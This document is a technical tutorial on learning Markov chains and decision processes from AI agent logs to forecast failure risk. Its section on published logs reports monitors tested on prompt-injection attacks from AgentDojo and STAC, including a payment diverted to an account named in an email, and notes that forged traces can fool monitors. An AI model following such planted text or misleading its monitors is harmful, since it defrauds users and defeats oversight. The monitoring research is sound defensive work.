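# Learning a Markov Model of an AI Agent's Behaviour from Its Logs

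## Agent logs, Markov chains and decision processes

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until a task ends. Each run leaves a log. From a few hundred logs, an engineer can count how often one kind of situation led to another and turn the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov model, which is a short list of situations with the chance of moving from each one to the next. The model gives the likely next step of a run and the chance that the run will fail. Engineers were fitting Markov models to the modules of computer programs by the late 1970s and to the commands of computer users in the 1990s. Agents are harder to model because their decisions come from a language model and their situation at any moment is a long stretch of text.

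### The agent loop and its log

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, consists of the system prompt, tool set, control loop and memory. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call. In the second case, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

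Each pass through the loop adds a call and a result to the log. In Bolin's example, the call names the tool (a command shell), gives its arguments (a command that prints a README file) and carries an identifier. The result carries the same identifier, so a reader can pair the two. The history keeps growing until it becomes very long and the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute. A single turn can include hundreds of calls.

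A trace is the logged sequence of one run's tool calls, observations and outcome. The agent's closing message is weak evidence of the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, for an agent that pays refunds, a person or program has to check the payment against the refund policy to determine the outcome.

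An agent can produce different traces on two runs of the same task because the model samples its output and tools sometimes fail. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that the agent and its environment together induce a probability distribution over finite traces. A Markov model is a compact approximation to that distribution.

### States and the Markov property

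A state is the label that the model-builder gives to an agent's situation at one step. The most faithful label would be the whole history so far. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration* (2026) formulates tool use this way, as a mapping from the tool set, the system prompt and the full dialogue history to the next action. Such a state includes everything the language model reads, but long histories hardly ever recur, and a single occurrence is not enough to estimate how often each action follows a state.

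Hence the need for a state abstraction, a rule that maps each logged situation to one of a small number of states. The rule throws information away, and whether it throws away too much is a question about the Markov property: the next state depends only on the present state, and not on how the run reached it. Write Xₜ for the state at step t. The property holds if, for every pair of states s and s′ and every possible past,

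Pr(Xₜ₊₁ = s′ | Xₜ = s, Xₜ₋₁, …, X₀) = P(s, s′).

A Markov chain has a finite set of states and, for each state s, a probability distribution over the next state. The probabilities P(s, s′) of moving from s to each state s′ add up to 1 and stay the same throughout a run. An absorbing state, such as success or failure, ends the run; formally, the chain stays there with probability 1. All other states in an agent's chain are transient, meaning that every run eventually leaves them for good.

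The quantity of most interest is a reachability probability: the chance that a run now in state s will ever enter some target state. Call it h(s). It equals 1 at the target and 0 at every other absorbing state, and at a transient state it is the average of its values one step later:

h(s) = Σ P(s, s′) h(s′), summed over all successors s′.

There is one such equation per transient state, and solving them together gives the risk from everywhere at once.

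### A refund agent in 200 runs

An invented example is an agent that handles refund requests for a shop. It has found the customer's order and can now either pay the refund or first call a tool that looks up the refund policy. Two transient states are enough: A, "order found, policy not checked", and B, "policy checked". Each of 200 logged runs starts in A and ends in either a correct refund or one that breaches the policy.

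| State | Agent's action | What followed | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | issues refund at once | correct refund | 30 |
| A | issues refund at once | breach of policy | 20 |
| A | calls policy check | time-out, back to A | 50 |
| A | calls policy check | policy found, on to B | 150 |
| B | issues refund | correct refund | 147 |
| B | issues refund | breach of policy | 3 |

The runs visit A 250 times, 200 times at the start and 50 times on returning after a time-out. Dividing the count of each transition by the number of visits to the state it leaves gives the chain's transition probabilities. From A, a run stays in A with probability 50/250 = 0.2, moves to B with probability 150/250 = 0.6, ends in a correct refund with probability 0.12 and ends in a breach with probability 0.08. From B, it ends in a correct refund with probability 0.98 and in a breach with probability 0.02.

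Now let h be the probability of an eventual breach. From B it is simply h(B) = 0.02. From A, a run can breach at once, or time out and face the same risk again, or go on to B:

h(A) = 0.08 + 0.2 h(A) + 0.6 × 0.02.

Moving the h(A) terms to one side gives 0.8 h(A) = 0.092, so h(A) = (0.08 + 0.6 × 0.02) / 0.8 = 0.115.

That is exactly the raw breach rate, 23 breaches in 200 runs. A chain fitted by plain counting to complete runs always reproduces the overall failure rate. Here the chain implies an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 visits to A per run and 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 visits to B, which are the observed averages (250/200 and 150/200). Multiplying each state's visits by its chance of a breach per visit and adding the results gives 1.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.115. In larger chains, the expected numbers of visits are the entries of the fundamental matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where Q holds the probabilities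 of moving among transient states and I is the identity matrix. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits absorbing Markov chains to agent traces, credits the matrix to the mathematicians Kemeny and Snell.

The overall failure rate can therefore be calculated without the model, by dividing 23 by 200. The model is useful because it gives the risk from each intermediate state, so an operator watching a live run can tell that the chance of a breach falls from 11.5% to 2% once the policy check succeeds. It can also be used to predict what would happen under conditions that the logs do not contain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a financial-technology team that ships a refund agent that passed 72% of benchmark tasks on the first try. The team then wants to know how reliable the agent would be with more steps allowed, or with a fallback search tool, and cannot work out either from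 the pass rate alone.

These answers depend on the Markov property holding. In the refund chain, a run that has just timed out three times in a row is in state A, so its calculated breach risk is still 0.115. A real agent that has read three error messages may well be more likely to skip the check. If it is, state A combines situations with different breach risks, and 0.115 is too low for some and too high for others.

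### Decision processes and policies

The chain's 0.6 for moving from A to B mixes two things: how often the agent chooses to check, and how often the policy tool responds. A Markov decision process (MDP) keeps them apart. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, define it by a finite set of states with an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function that assigns to each state and available action a distribution over successors (plus labels that mark states of interest). Write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a, taken in s, leads to s′. The probabilities with which the agent chooses each action form its policy, σ(a | s). Fixing a policy that looks only at the present state turns the MDP back into a chain:

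Pσ(s, s′) = Σ σ(a | s) P(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a.

(Volk and colleagues use policies that pick one action outright. A language model that samples its output calls for the randomised kind.)

In state A, the refund agent's policy is to refund at once with probability 50/250 = 0.2 and to check with probability 0.8. An immediate refund breaches the refund policy with probability 20/50 = 0.4, and a check leads to B with probability 150/200 = 0.75. The probability of moving from A to B is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as in the Markov chain.

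With the two factors separate, either can change while the other stays fixed. If the policy tool starts timing out on half of its calls, the run stays in A with probability 0.4 and moves to B with probability 0.4. The breach risk rises to (0.08 + 0.4 × 0.02) / 0.6, or about 14.7%, because every time-out gives the agent another opportunity to skip the check. If the harness instead blocks any refund before a successful check, the breach risk falls to 2%. The 2% figure assumes that the cases the agent used to refund immediately would, after a check, turn out like the cases it did check. This assumption cannot be confirmed from the logs.

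Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm take a Markov model and a formally stated property, and compute the probability that a run satisfies the property, to a guaranteed precision, by solving equations like those above. On an MDP, they can also find the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could produce. For the refund agent, the highest probability of a breach is 0.4, if it never checks, and the lowest is 0.02, if it always checks.

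### Origins in software reliability and intrusion detection

Reliability engineers came to these models because programs consist of parts. Littlewood (1979), in *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure*, treated transfers of control between a program's modules as a semi-Markov process, a relative of the Markov chain in which the time spent in each state may follow its own distribution. Both the modules and the transfers between them could fail. Cheung (1980), in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, observed that a program with known errors can still serve its users well if their requests don't run the defective parts. The reliability a user experiences therefore depends on how reliable each module is and how often control passes to it. Cheung combined the two in a simple Markov model with measured transition probabilities, and worked out which modules most affected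 the program's reliability. The same analysis applies to the refund agent's two states. A accounts for 0.10 of the 0.115, so effort spent on B would be mostly wasted.

*A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Whittaker and Thomason, 1994) is the closest precedent for fitting a Markov chain to agent logs. Whittaker and Thomason mapped recorded sequences of user inputs to states, counted the transitions and normalised the counts. They used random walks through the chain as test cases. During testing they kept a second chain, adding a new state for each failure at the point where it occurred. To find the probability of a run without failures, they made the failure states absorbing and solved the same kind of equation as for h(A).

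Security researchers used Markov chains differently, to detect abnormal behaviour, which has low probability under a chain fitted to normal behaviour. In *A Hybrid High-order Markov Chain Model for Computer Intrusion Detection*, Ju and Vardi (1999) profiled 50 Unix users at a research lab from 5,000 commands each. They then inserted blocks of other people's commands into the later records and tested whether the profiles could detect them. They judged a chain based on only the previous command too crude, so they used the previous ten.

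Researchers already disagreed about whether the order of events matters enough to justify a Markov model. In *Probabilistic Techniques for Intrusion Detection Based on Computer Audit Data*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2001) tested several detection methods on the same audit records. They found that using the order of events as well as their frequencies helped somewhat, but frequencies alone detected intrusions well with much less computation. They also warned that a detector of this type will raise false alarms over behaviour that is irregular but harmless. Both points apply to agents, and a Markov model of an agent should outperform a simple count of its tool calls to justify the extra work.

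Research on AI agents has continued both lines of work. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* belongs to the reliability tradition. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) learns a Markov decision process (MDP) from an agent's tool calls while the agent runs and passes it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

### Three difficulties

Choosing the states is the hardest step to reduce to rules. Whittaker and Thomason modelled a menu program whose behaviour depended on the cursor's position (five values) and whether the user had defined a project (yes or no). This gave ten states, plus a few for the other screens and for starting and stopping. For an agent, the model-builder has no such list of variables. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) says that an agent's state structure "is never written down" and sets out to learn the states from the logs.

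Richer states make the estimates less reliable, because the same logs must be used to estimate more probabilities. Ju and Vardi calculated that a chain over 500 commands has 249,500 free parameters, and that looking back two commands instead of one raises the number to nearly 125 million. They reduced the number by grouping each user's rare commands under a single label and by using a formula in which each further command of history adds only one parameter. Estimates can be uncertain even in the two-state refund chain. Its 2% breach risk from B is based on only three breaches, and one more or one fewer would have made it 2.7% or 1.3%.

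An agent's behaviour can also change after the logging stops. Whittaker and Thomason reset the counts in their testing chain whenever the software was fixed, so that the chain described only the current version. Ju and Vardi could not tell when to reset, because users' habits drift without notice, and if they kept updating a profile they risked training it on an intruder's commands. Agents undergo both kinds of change. The operator knows when somebody edits the prompt or adds a tool, but a supplier can alter the underlying model, or the shop can change its refund policy, without the agent's log recording it.

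## What to log, and whether to fit a chain or a decision process

A Markov model can distinguish two situations only if the log records a difference between them. To tell the refund agent's state A (policy not checked) from state B (policy checked), the model-builder needs the result of every policy call. If the log recorded only tool names, the 50 calls that timed out would look the same as the 150 that succeeded.

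### What to record at each tool call

In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) built a system that intercepts an agent's tool calls and learns an MDP from the records. At each call it stores the tool's name, the arguments, the result and a snapshot of variables the developer selected. Goal variables hold the fixed context of the task, such as the user's request. Checkpoint variables are flags for progress, such as whether a program's tests have passed. State variables hold running statistics and by-products, such as step counts, exception counts, the size of a code change and summaries of results.

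Checkpoint variables define success and failure for the model checker, while state variables are used to build a state abstraction, which TriCEGAR learns automatically. For the refund agent, the order number and the customer's request would be goal variables, "policy checked" and "refund paid" would be checkpoints, and the number of time-outs so far would be a state variable. The two-state chain leaves out the time-out count, but anyone who suspects that the agent skips the check more often after several time-outs will need it to split state A.

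A complete trace is enough to recompute a counter like this later, but not to recover the contents of the order database at the moment of the call. It is also not enough to recover the prompt the language model read if the harness had already replaced part of the history with a shorter substitute and logged only the original.

### Endings and versions

The logs also need to record each run's outcome, and the data must include the failed runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* criticises existing approaches that work from single traces or from successful runs only, because they miss the structure across runs needed to predict failure. If the 23 breaches were left out of the refund logs, the fitted chain would give a breach risk of zero.

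Aborted runs are harder to count. Suppose that 20 further runs each time out three times and then stop, still in state A. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats a run that stops before its outcome is known as censored, so it counts the transitions before the cut and adds no ending. The 60 extra time-outs then raise the expected number of visits to A from 1.25 to 1.55 and leave the breach risk at 0.115. But if the harness stopped these runs because they had reached its step limit, the customers got no answer and the runs failed, which means that 43 of the 220 runs (19.5%) failed. TriCEGAR allows for this by letting an overrun budget count as failure. The log therefore has to record what stopped each run. Runs that a supervisor stopped because they looked wrong are harder still, because their missing endings are probably the bad ones and no counting rule can restore them.

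Version identifiers matter because pooling counts is valid only if the same probabilities generated every run. Suppose the first 100 refund runs used one system prompt and produced all 50 immediate refunds, while the other 100 used a revised prompt and always checked. If checked refunds breach the policy at the same 2% rate under both prompts, the first prompt has 21 breaches in 100 runs and the second has 2. The pooled breach rate is 11.5%, which is wrong for both versions of the agent. If each trace records the prompt version, the two sets of runs are easy to separate. Recording the versions of the language model, the tools and the shop's refund policy matters for the same reason.

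### What published logs leave out

Several benchmarks publish the recorded runs of their agents, so researchers can measure the effect of incomplete logs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) worked only from such recordings, which they replayed through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against rules written in temporal logic. Most of their material came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to divert an agent from its task, and STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks made up of calls that each look harmless on their own. Each of their five rules required an earlier approval for a risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data to outsiders.

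The AgentDojo test used 6,680 attacked runs and 123 ordinary runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rules fired on 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also fired on 29.3% of the ordinary runs (95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%), which is far too often for a system that blocks actions. On the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but fired on 79.2% of ordinary runs.

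AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" was never true and each temporal logic rule tested only the tool's type. A list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

Where the traces did hold relevant history, the rules improved. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs with identical tool names: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run the money goes to a supplier who appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run it goes to an account number that occurs only in the text of an email. A payment rule that fires only on payees absent from earlier account data cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Those false-alarm rates come from just 25 ordinary runs, but across 700 such runs of many models the change removed 75 false alarms and added none. In a Markov model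 of this agent, whether the payee is known belongs in the state. (An attacker who can write into a trace can also mislead a monitor that trusts it.)

Kekatos and colleagues then counted how many traces expose each kind of information, adding R-Judge, a collection of 571 labelled agent records:

| Information in the trace | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
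| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| Structured state | none | none | none |

Extra columns alone would not fix this, because AgentDojo gives the user a single message at the start of each run, so nobody can approve an action later. As a control, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark whose written policy tells the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing a record. The user explicitly gave permission before the change in 52.5% of these runs, compared with 0.6% in STAC.

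One proposal lists twelve fields to log for every event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain (how far to trust the origin of the data). The harness has all of these available when it makes a call. The list suits a monitor that judges one run at a time. A log meant for a Markov model also needs the outcome and the versions, which the list omits.

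It also helps to keep the raw calls, so that labelling errors can be corrected later. Kekatos and colleagues used the keyword "ack" to recognise acknowledgements, but it also matched the names of Slack tools. They could correct this and one similar error only because they still had the original records, and the corrections raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### AgentGuard, from log to model checker

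*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. AgentGuard (Koohestani, September 2025) is an attempt to estimate the probability of outcomes over the rest of the run.

To use AgentGuard, a developer lists the states, actions and properties of interest in a configuration file and adds a logging call to the agent's code. While the agent works, AgentGuard turns each raw tool call and its result into an event of the form (state, action, next state). A background thread adds the event to running counts and updates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. Periodically, the thread writes the resulting MDP in PRISM's input language and uses Storm to compute the probabilities and expected costs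 named in the configuration file. AgentGuard prints the results and, if one crosses a threshold, can call a function supplied by the developer, for instance to alert a person.

Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. RepairAgent's harness already moves it between named stages such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and these stages serve as the states. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and a developer defines its states by hand. The example uses illustrative figures, such as a 75% probability that RepairAgent searches the code base after forming a hypothesis and a 25% probability that it looks for similar API calls. Koohestani does not compare predicted success rates with actual ones.

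The proposed queries compute the maximum probability of success, the minimum expected number of cycles to completion, and the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix. Koohestani interprets the maximum probability of success as the likelihood of a fix, for use in deciding when to intervene. This is a mistake, and an easy one to make with any MDP learned from logs.

### What maximum and minimum probabilities mean

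According to *The P operator*, a page of the PRISM model checker's manual, a query for the maximum or minimum probability on an MDP returns the highest or lowest value over all policies. RepairAgent's 75/25 split is part of one particular policy, so Storm does not use it to compute a maximum.

For the refund agent, the highest breach probability satisfies

h(A) = max{0.4, 0.25 h(A) + 0.75 × 0.02}.

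The first term stands for an immediate refund and the second for a policy check. The solution is 0.40, reached by never checking, and replacing max with min gives 0.02, reached by always checking. The real agent, which skips the check on 20% of its visits to A, has the chain's risk of 0.115. For an agent that skips with probability q,

h(A) = (0.4q + 0.015(1 − q)) / (0.75 + 0.25q),

which gives 4.5% for q = 0.05, 11.5% for q = 0.2 and 23.7% for q = 0.5.

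All of these agents have the same maximum and minimum, because neither depends on q. An operator who watched only these two values would miss a change in the agent's habits from q = 0.05 to q = 0.5, which multiplies the breaches by five. An operator who read the maximum probability of a correct refund as this agent's success rate would expect 98%, but the rate in the logs is 88.5%.

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani et al.) correctly interprets the extremes as upper and lower envelopes over the possible ways of selecting tools. It also calls them conservative risk indicators and suggests a warning when the minimum probability of failure passes a threshold. "Conservative" is hard to defend for a minimum. The refund agent's minimum, for example, stays at 2% however often the agent skips the check. A high minimum is informative, since it means that even the best choice of tools would not rescue the run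 and that rewriting the prompt is unlikely to help, but a warning at that point comes late.

The extremes are useful for guarantees. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain that verifying a property on an MDP means checking that it holds for every possible strategy (their word for a policy). If the maximum breach probability is below the shop's tolerance, no prompt or language model can push the risk above that tolerance through its choice of tools, provided that the probabilities of the tools' results stay the same. The refund agent fails this test at any tolerance below 40%. Once the harness blocks refunds until a check succeeds, the maximum drops to 2%, equal to the minimum, so tool choice no longer affects the breach risk.

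PRISM can also output the policy that attains the minimum or maximum. PRISM's *Adversaries* describes this output as a chain that keeps a single choice in each state. For a maximum breach probability, the chain shows which choices the harness should forbid. A shop that accepts a breach probability between the two can use the formula above to limit how often the agent skips the check. To keep breaches under 5%, for example, the agent may skip it on at most 6% of its visits to A.

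Here "all policies" means only those that use logged actions, because TriCEGAR treats any transition missing from the logs as impossible. If none of the 200 runs had included an immediate refund, the MDP would not contain that action in state A, and the maximum would be 0.02. Both the 0.02 and the 0.40 are extrapolated from one group of cases to all of them, and the 0.40 comes from the 50 cases that the agent refunded at once. The chain's 0.115 doesn't need this extrapolation, because it describes the agent's own mixture of cases.

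The meaning of an MDP's maximum also depends on what the model-builder has left open. AgentGuard and TriCEGAR leave open the agent's choice of tool. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani and colleagues leave open the behaviour of unmodelled tools and treat the agent's choices as random, so a maximum from their kind of MDP is a worst case over the environment. Uncertainty about the probabilities adds a further range, which PRISM's *Uncertain Models* keeps separate from the range over policies. If the shop knows only that its policy tool times out on between 25% and 50% of calls, the existing agent's breach risk lies between 11.5% and 14.7%. This range reflects uncertainty about the timeout rate, whereas the much wider range of 2% to 40% comes from varying the policy.

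The chain is the right model for forecasting how the present agent will do, and the MDP is the right one for working out what any agent could do with these tools. The choice can wait until after logging if the logs record actions, because counts of (state, action, next state) are enough to fit either model. Counts of (state, next state) are enough only for the chain.

### Building the chain by querying the model

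One can also find out what an agent does in each state by querying the language model instead of using logs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this by extending COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies with Storm. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the underlying procedure. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action in every state it reaches, and adds only the successors of that action. In the version for language models, one function writes the state out as a prompt and another extracts an action from the reply. This produces a complete chain with no sampling error, including states so rare that they might never appear in a log.

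Gross and colleagues tested five small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three toy tasks. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth model's probability of falling in was zero, but it could reach only four squares and a path from the start to the goal takes at least seven, so it could never reach the goal. A failure probability on its own can therefore make an agent that does nothing look safe.

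Most of these chains took seconds or minutes to build, but the time depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, needed over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and reached the five-hour limit on a simulated stock market. With Llama 3.2, the stock market chain, which has 691 states, took about 11 minutes.

The method requires an exact MDP of the environment and an agent that sees only the current state, not the history. It also requires identical replies to identical prompts, which Gross and colleagues obtained by fixing the random seeds. The result is then exact only for the agent with those seeds. If the refund agent received the same prompt on every visit to A, a fixed seed would make it always check or always refund at once. The method would then give a breach risk of 0.02 or 0.40, not the 0.115 of the agent that customers deal with.

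Using the language model's token probabilities would avoid fixed seeds, but it can require a very large chain. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) builds a chain over the text, in which each state is the string so far and each transition adds a token. To keep the chain finite, the method limits the number of candidate tokens and the length of the output, and sends the leftover probability to a terminal state. Even five candidates at each of ten steps allow nearly ten million strings, and a single tool call can be longer than ten tokens.

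Querying is therefore feasible for games, simulators and rigid workflows whose rules are already written down, but nobody has an exact MDP of a shop's customers. A mixed approach may still work for the refund agent. We could estimate how often the agent skips the check by replaying recorded prompts from state A many times, without paying any refunds. The time-out rate and the share of breaches would still have to come from the logs.

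### How the agent's memory limits the choice

The chains and MDPs described so far have finitely many states, which is not enough to represent some agents. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani and colleagues argue that whether a finite number is enough depends on the memory that the harness lets an agent keep between steps. In their example, a finite chain or MDP can represent the behaviour of a flight-booking agent that remembers only a destination, a date and a budget, each with a limited set of values.

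The agent may also put the booking aside to check the user's calendar and then resume where it left off. If such interruptions can nest to any depth, the agent needs a stack of unfinished tasks, and the model has to be a probabilistic pushdown system, which is a finite set of states plus a stack. If the agent can write notes and files without limit and reread them in any order, it can in principle carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether it will ever reach a given state.

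An agent's class depends on how its harness is configured, so one framework can produce agents of every class. An agent that rereads only a fixed window of its history may have a finite model, but not if it also has an unlimited notebook. Several agents with bounded memory still form a finite system unless they share an unbounded store. Step limits, token budgets and storage quotas also make a finite model possible.

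Deployed agents nearly always have limits of this sort, so the undecidability result rarely matters in practice. The main obstacle is the number of configurations. A memory of ten slots with ten possible values each already has ten billion, and a model-builder with 200 traces has to merge nearly all of them. Koohestani and colleagues call a merger exact for control if the merged configurations allow the same moves. That condition doesn't depend on how probable the moves are, so the refund agent's state A meets it even if time-outs change how often the agent checks.

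## Defining states by hand, and when two situations may share a state

A model that has to produce probabilities needs a stricter rule for merging situations than "they allow the same moves". Two situations may share a state if, for every action, they lead to the same distribution over next states and outcomes. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, state the rule for a partition, which sorts all situations into blocks. They call a partition homogeneous if, for each action, the situations in a block all have the same probability of moving to each other block. Write φ(x) for the state that the abstraction assigns to situation x. Then φ(x) = φ(y) requires, for every action a and every block s′,

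Σ P(x, a, z) = Σ P(y, a, z), with both sums over the situations z in s′.

The two situations need only lead to the same blocks, not to the same situations within them, so whether x and y can share a state depends on which other situations the model-builder has merged. Dean and Givan give an algorithm that starts from any partition and finds the coarsest homogeneous partition that refines it. For the refund agent, the starting blocks could be "correct refund", "breach" and "unfinished". A refund breaches the policy with probability 0.40 before a successful check and 0.02 after it, so the unfinished block has to split into A and B. Situations that can share a block under this rule are called bisimilar, and the relation between them is called bisimulation.

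### Small orders and large orders

State A itself fails the rule if the size of the order matters. Suppose that the log records it, and that the 50 unchecked refunds divide like this:

| Order | Unchecked refunds | Breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 13 | 0.325 |
| Large | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Both | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |

The pooled rate of 0.40 matches neither group's rate. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines a merged state's transition probabilities as a weighted average of its members' probabilities. When the estimates come from logs, each member's weight is its share of the logged cases: 0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.40. If a sale raised large orders to half of the unchecked refunds, the pooled rate would rise to 0.51, even though the risk for each order size had not changed.

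The merge also distorts the MDP's maximum breach probability of 0.40, which assumes that all 200 orders resemble the 50 that the agent refunded without checking. Suppose that 100 of the 200 orders were large. In that case, the agent skipped the check on 40 of the 100 small orders but only 10 of the 100 large ones. An agent that never checked would breach the policy on 51% of orders.

A published model contains the same mistake on a larger scale. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated workplace tasks and described each step by the most sensitive data the agent had read so far (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it had used so far (four) and how reversible its actions were (three). Twelve ordered rules reduced the 60 combinations to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. In the chain fitted to all tasks, a run at the mild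 level was more likely to reach a violation within five steps (46.3%) than a run at the critical level (29.5%).

That ordering is backwards, mainly because the chain pooled four types of task. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, compared with 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs, and the mild level appeared disproportionately in the communication runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori then fitted a separate chain to each type. From the mild level, the five-step risk was 85.1% in communication tasks and under 5% in both system administration and debugging. Fitting four chains amounts to adding the task type to the state, which turns five states into 20.

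Dhodapkar and Pishori's five levels also lack a state for a finished task. Violation is the only absorbing state, so under the chain every run has a 100% chance of violating eventually. They attribute this to risk that only accumulates, while noting that real agents finish and stop. Adding an absorbing "completed" state would remove this certainty.

### Which merges suit which question

Some questions need less than matching probabilities. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted abstractions into five types by what they preserve, and the same three researchers summarise the types in a later paper (Walsh, Li and Littman, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*). Several types refer to the value of an action, which is the expected total reward from taking it and then following some policy. If a breach costs 1 and nothing else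 counts, the value of an action is minus the breach risk. The types run from strictest to loosest:

| What merged situations must share | May small and large orders share state A? |
|---|---|
| Probabilities and immediate rewards of every action | No |
| Value of every action, under every policy | No |
| Value of every action, under the best policy | No (risk of 0.325 against 0.70 for an immediate refund) |
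| The best action and its value | Yes (check first, with a 2% risk) |
| The best action | Yes (check first) |

The two "yes" answers assume that a check works equally well for both sizes of order.

Someone can ignore order size if they only want to know what the agent ought to do in state A, but not if they want to know the risk of an immediate refund. Users can ask a model checker about almost anything, such as the chance of a breach within five steps or the expected number of time-outs, so a general-purpose model should aim for the strictest type. Koohestani and colleagues classify the states of their agent models as this type.

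The fifth and loosest type is risky even for choosing actions. According to Walsh and colleagues, the best policy in the merged model is also best in the original for the first four types, but may not be for the fifth. Two situations may share a best action even though one carries a 2% risk and the other 30%. Once they are merged into one state, the model cannot show that an earlier step should have steered towards the safer one.

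All five types leave out the habits of the agent that produced the logs. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes bisimulation as very restrictive because the Markov property has to hold under any policy. A weaker condition can be enough to forecast one agent's behaviour. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) merges situation-action pairs that have the same distribution of total reward under one fixed policy, and proves that this never needs more groups than bisimulation, provided that the policy depends only on the merged state.

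For example, suppose the refund agent skips the check on 20% of its visits to A when the order is small and on just under 9% when it is large. Both kinds of order then have a breach risk of about 9.6%, so a chain that forecasts only breaches can merge them into one state. The merge stops being safe once the agent's behaviour changes.

A state definition can also be detailed enough for the MDP but not for the chain. Suppose the agent skips the check more often after three time-outs, but each action has the same results as before. Without a time-out count in the state, the MDP's maximum and minimum are still correct, but the chain's forecast is wrong.

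### When the match is only approximate

Two groups of logged situations will almost never have identical estimated probabilities, so in practice the rule needs a tolerance. Abel and colleagues merge situations whose action values under the best policy differ by at most ε, and prove that acting on the merged model then costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in total reward. Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If the merge instead requires rewards and transition probabilities to be within ε, the bound is

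2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)³,

where n is the number of original situations. With γ = 0.9 and only ten situations, this comes to 18,200ε. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only for ε below about 0.0005, and nobody can measure probabilities that finely from a few hundred runs. (It is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.)

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gives a bound that is easier to use for agents, because it covers a fixed number of steps instead of using a discount factor. It compares the next-state probabilities of any two histories that share a state and are followed by the same action. If the absolute differences between those probabilities never add up to more than η, an allowance of Tη/2 is enough for a safe upper bound on the risk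 over T steps. With η = 0.02 and ten steps, the allowance is ten percentage points.

For small and large orders the sum is 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, which gives an allowance of 0.375 for a single step. The pooled rate understates the risk of a large order by 0.30, which is within that allowance. Over ten steps the allowance would be 3.75, which is useless for a probability, so it is better to undo this merge.

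### Turning a safety rule into bits

People who define states by hand usually start with conditions that seem important and look at probabilities only later. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) takes the conditions from a safety rule. In its running example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The rule contains three true-or-false conditions, or predicates: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. ProbGuard maps each situation to a vector of bits, one per predicate. The vector (1, 0, 0) means that the stove is on, the agent is outside the kitchen, and the time limit has not passed.

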